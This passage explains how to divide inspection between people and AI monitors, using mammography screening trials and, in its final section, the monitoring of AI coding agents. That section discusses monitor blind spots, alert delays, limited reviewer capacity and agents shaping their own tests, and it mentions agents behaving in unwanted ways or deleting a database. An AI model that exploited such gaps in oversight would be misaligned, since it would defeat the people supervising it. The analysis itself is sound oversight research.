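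### Choosing which cases to hand over

This last arrangement works well only if the monitor's scores show which documents need a person. In *selective prediction*, a model decides the cases it is confident about and passes the others on. Researchers usually judge such a system by its *coverage*, the share of cases it decides alone, and by its error rate on those cases. In the example, the monitor clears 94,911 documents without a reader, so its coverage is about 95%. Two of those documents contain an error, which gives an error rate of about 0.002%.

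This error rate is the same measure as elusion, which is low for any system when errors are rare. The share of all errors that end up among the cleared documents is a more useful measure.

*Learning to defer* also takes the person's ability into account. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of being wrong about each of two documents. On one the person would be wrong 2% of the time, and on the other 15%. Selective prediction treats the two alike. A system that has learned to defer hands over only the first, because on the second the person would probably make matters worse. In general, it hands over a case when

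expected loss from the model's mistakes > expected loss from the person's mistakes + cost of the person's time.

To learn this rule, the system needs past cases with the model's verdict, the person's verdict and the truth. When errors are rare, it is hard to collect enough of these cases. In 10,000 of the invented documents, a reader would miss only about three errors, too few to show what kinds people tend to overlook. The rule also changes which cases people see. If errors are more common in the cases they now receive, their catch rate may rise, and the rates the system learned from would be out of date.

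Both methods have trouble with the model's blind spots, because its confidence comes from the same knowledge that led it to miss the error. A monitor with an old price list would confidently clear documents with the old prices and send people the ones with the correct new prices. If the monitor's 10 misses had scores like those of ordinary sound documents, the 4,000 would contain fewer than one of those misses, and the process in the table would stop 82 errors instead of 88.

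In breast screening, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared two versions of a system that scores each examination from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had already caught, up from 87.1%. For *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, the share barely changed (44.5%, compared with 45.0%). Many interval cancers may have been invisible at screening, but a rule that assigned extra readers only to top-scoring examinations would have sent them no more of these cases than before.

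As with sampling, it helps to choose some documents for reasons unrelated to the model's confidence, such as a recent change of policy.

### A randomised trial in Sweden

The best field evidence on dividing inspection between people and a model comes from MASAI, a trial of AI-supported mammography in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram first. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

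Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported that radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group than in the control group (61,248 compared with 109,692), or about 1.2 readings per woman instead of 2.1. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that radiologists in the AI group also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0.

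The saving in work is what we would expect from the arithmetic. Two people reading all 100,000 documents in the invented example would make 200,000 readings and stop 91 errors. If one person read everything and a second read only the flagged documents, they would make 101,089 readings and stop 89. Routing alone would therefore stop slightly fewer errors. Since the Swedish radiologists found more cancers with fewer readings, the AI's scores and marks must have improved the readings, unless the difference was due to chance. The trial tested routing, scores and marks together, so it can't show how much the scores and marks each contributed.

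A higher detection rate doesn't show how many cancers the radiologists missed. For that, the researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, published the results:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
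|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The AI group had 12% fewer (82 compared with 93), with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the method narrowly passed. The difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result under the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases". *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, more accurately calls the reduction nonsignificant.

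The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but roughly two thirds of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding more cancers at screening raises it even if interval cancers stay the same. With the control group's rate of interval cancers, the AI group would still have had a sensitivity of about 78%.

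It is uncertain how those extra cancers would have developed if screening had missed them. The AI group had about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening but only about 0.2 fewer in the following two years. Most of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, later, or not at all. Finding cancers that would never have caused harm is called *overdiagnosis*, and it would make the method look better without helping anyone. The expert panel thinks a real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

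### What interval cancers measure

Screening is prone to verification bias because women with normal mammograms don't have biopsies. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, help reveal missed cancers because a growing cancer usually leads to a diagnosis whatever the radiologist thought. In a randomised trial, cancers that appear for reasons unrelated to the reading should be about equally common in both groups.

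But an interval cancer isn't always a miss. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Even knowing that cancer had later been found, they saw signs of it in 31% and nothing abnormal in the other 69%. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed three-dimensional mammograms from 46 cases and classed 17% as clear misses, 41% as correctly read, and the rest as having minimal signs. A count of interval cancers also leaves out missed cancers that grow too slowly to be noticed within two years.

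Interval cancers that no radiologist could have seen make it harder to detect a difference between two methods. Suppose that 31% of the interval cancers in MASAI's control group were visible misses, as in the Swiss programme, and that invisible ones were equally common in both groups. The 12% reduction in interval cancers would then mean about 39% fewer visible misses. At the upper end of the confidence interval, 18% more interval cancers would mean about 58% more visible misses. The trial's results make a large increase in misses unlikely but don't rule it out.

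### Letting radiologists choose in Germany

The German PRAIM study was over four times as large as MASAI but did not assign women at random. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed the examinations of 461,818 women at 12 sites, read by 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each examination, and each could choose whether to use viewing software with AI support. An examination counted in the AI group if at least one of them used it.

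The AI used *decision referral*, a form of selective prediction. It tagged examinations it classified as normal with high confidence, withheld an alert for those it classified as highly suspicious, and gave no prediction for the rest. Radiologists judged each suspicious examination before seeing the alert. The software showed the alert and the suspicious area only if they called the examination normal, and then prompted them to reconsider.

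Radiologists in the AI group found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the control group, a difference of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. The detection rates depend heavily on a statistical adjustment; without it, they were 6.4 and 6.0. Some radiologists had used the AI software to read the examinations it tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the others, which put more of the cancers in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to examinations that could have ended up in either group, and they found no sign of leftover bias when they tested the method with a made-up intervention. That is reassuring, though random assignment would have avoided the problem.

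Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts that their verdict might be wrong, changed their minds 1,077 times and found 204 cancers as a result. At least 9% of the alerts were therefore right, close to the invented monitor's precision of 8%. The 204 were about an eighth of all the cancers found in the AI group, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them anyway. Nobody yet knew how many of the 1,156 alerts that the radiologists rejected had also pointed to cancers.

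In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations that the AI had tagged as normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. They read these examinations in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for those the AI did not classify. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations that the AI had classed as normal, or 0.23 per 1,000. The "normal" tag may have made radiologists less careful, which would fit the experiments on automation bias, but the evidence is weak because there were few cancers and the groups differed in other ways.

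Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, there would have been 56.7% fewer readings, and the AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group. However, this calculation accounts only for cancers that radiologists found despite the tag. It omits cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, which would show up only in the follow-up on interval cancers. The study had not yet completed that follow-up.

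The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD tested a different arrangement, in which an AI system replaced one of the two radiologists. The AI and one radiologist found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from no difference to 9% more. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another part of the same study, in which the AI was added as a third reader. The radiologists did not see its results, and any examination it scored above a set level went to a group discussion, even if both radiologists had passed it. This resembles having people read everything separately from the monitor and then settle the disagreements. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* warns against averaging the results of such trials, because they tested different things.

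### Why screening is a favourable case

Screening has several features that most work with AI lacks. Radiologists look for one disease in the same kinds of image year after year. They have trained for this task, and screening programmes had already measured how well pairs of them performed without AI. A biopsy can settle most suspicious cases, and follow-up reveals many of the misses.

AI-drafted documents can contain dozens of kinds of error, and the drafting model may change every few months. Readers of these documents may have had no training in finding errors. An error that everyone misses may never be discovered, or its effects may appear without anyone connecting them to the document.

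Even in screening, the images a model sees aren't perfectly stable. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on past examinations from Britain's National Health Service, then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The live images differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the system's threshold.

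A trial comparing two arrangements would also have to be large, because the errors are rare. MASAI followed about 106,000 women for two years, and its confidence interval still runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Suppose an organisation split the 100,000 invented documents at random between two equally effective arrangements, and every remaining error eventually came to light. If people read only the flagged documents, about 18 errors would remain in each half, and the confidence interval for the ratio between them would run from about half to nearly double.

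### Monitoring coding agents

AI companies also monitor the coding agents that their own staff use, but the evidence about what these monitors miss is much weaker. OpenAI described its system in March 2026. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), a monitor based on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, within 30 minutes of a session's end. It assigns suspicious sessions a category and a severity level, and people investigate them.

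People read only what OpenAI's monitor flags. Less than 0.1% of traffic was outside the system, mainly from local or custom set-ups. Over five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's deliberate tests. It raised no alerts of the highest severity in real conversations.

Coverage and sensitivity are easy to confuse. A monitor can read 99.9% of sessions and still miss most of the errors in them. The alert rate does set an upper limit, because

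sensitivity ≤ share of sessions flagged ÷ share of sessions with an error.

OpenAI's monitor raised moderate alerts in at most about one session in 10,000, but the published numbers are not enough to work out what share of problems of that severity it caught. It could have caught all of them if they were as rare as the alerts, but at most a tenth if they occurred in one session in 1,000.

OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure the share of problems the monitor misses in ordinary traffic, but reported that the monitor had flagged every session that employees reported separately, as well as others. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the comparison covers only problems that employees noticed. Its strength also depends on the number of reports. If there were 30, the monitor could still miss up to about 10% of problems of that kind, by the rule of three.

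One case the monitor flagged also led OpenAI to rewrite an instruction that had been encouraging the unwanted behaviour, which then became less frequent. A late alert can help fix a recurring fault, but it can't stop an agent from deleting a database half an hour before the alert arrives.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines this delay and other weaknesses in how AI companies supervise coding agents. It applies methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. In the paper's model of that company, code changes pass through automated checks and a human reviewer before they enter the codebase. The monitor produces its risk score only after a session has ended, so the reviewer may approve a change before the score is available.

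Delay also lowers end-to-end sensitivity. If half of the invented documents went out before the monitor's flag reached a reader, the process would stop about 31 errors in time instead of 63. People might still find and repair the other 31 or so, but whether that is enough depends on whether the harm can be undone.

The number of flags people can read also limits how many errors they stop. Carlucci and colleagues note that Anthropic's reviewers get through roughly thirty summaries a week, after automated filters narrow down the cases. At that pace, the invented monitor's 1,089 flags would take about 36 weeks. If 100,000 new documents arrived every month and people could read only 130 flags a month, chosen at random, they would stop seven or eight of every 100 errors. A filter that put the most serious flags first would do better, but it could also miss errors that the monitor had flagged.

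In the researchers' account, a well-designed system can weaken gradually without any part of it failing. Code changes increase while the number of reviewers stays the same. Staff grant exceptions to the rules and don't revoke them. They also remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, which is particularly risky when errors are rare. If a kind of error occurs twice a year on average, a rule that catches 90% of cases still has a 41% chance of catching nothing in six months. These changes respond to the same pressures, so several safeguards can weaken together.

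Other changes are sudden. When a company introduces a new model, the agent's behaviour changes, but the monitor's thresholds are still set for the old model.

Carlucci and colleagues also question how independent the human reviewer is. An agent usually submits its code with an explanation, and a reviewer who reads the explanation first may just confirm it rather than judge the code. Over time, agents also write more of the tests and documentation that reviewers rely on, so an agent's habitual mistakes can become part of the standard for judging its work. Asking reviewers to read the code before the explanation might help, as judging first did in some of the mammogram experiments, but no one has measured the effect in code review.

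These are plausible risks, not findings about any company. The researchers had no access to internal data and described how the work is supposed to happen, which may differ from what people do. They used language models to suggest some of the patterns, and they say other analysts might have produced a different list. They also couldn't say how likely or serious each problem is.

They recommend that companies regularly report figures such as monitoring coverage, the time from alert to intervention, code changes per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions. Companies would give an auditor the full details in confidence and publish a summary. These figures would show whether the system was under strain. But none of them measures sensitivity, so a company could do well on all of them with a monitor that missed half of all errors. The researchers also suggest checking the quality of a sample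 of human reviews. This comes closer to measuring sensitivity, but only if the sample includes changes the monitor did not flag.

Software faults that surface after a change is approved may be a counterpart to interval cancers. Companies keep a history of code changes, so they can often trace a fault to the change that introduced it and check whether the monitor and the reviewer had passed it. To compare two review arrangements, a company could assign changes to them at random and count the serious faults that surface within six months of approval. The count would be incomplete, like the count of interval cancers, but it would include errors that nobody noticed during review.
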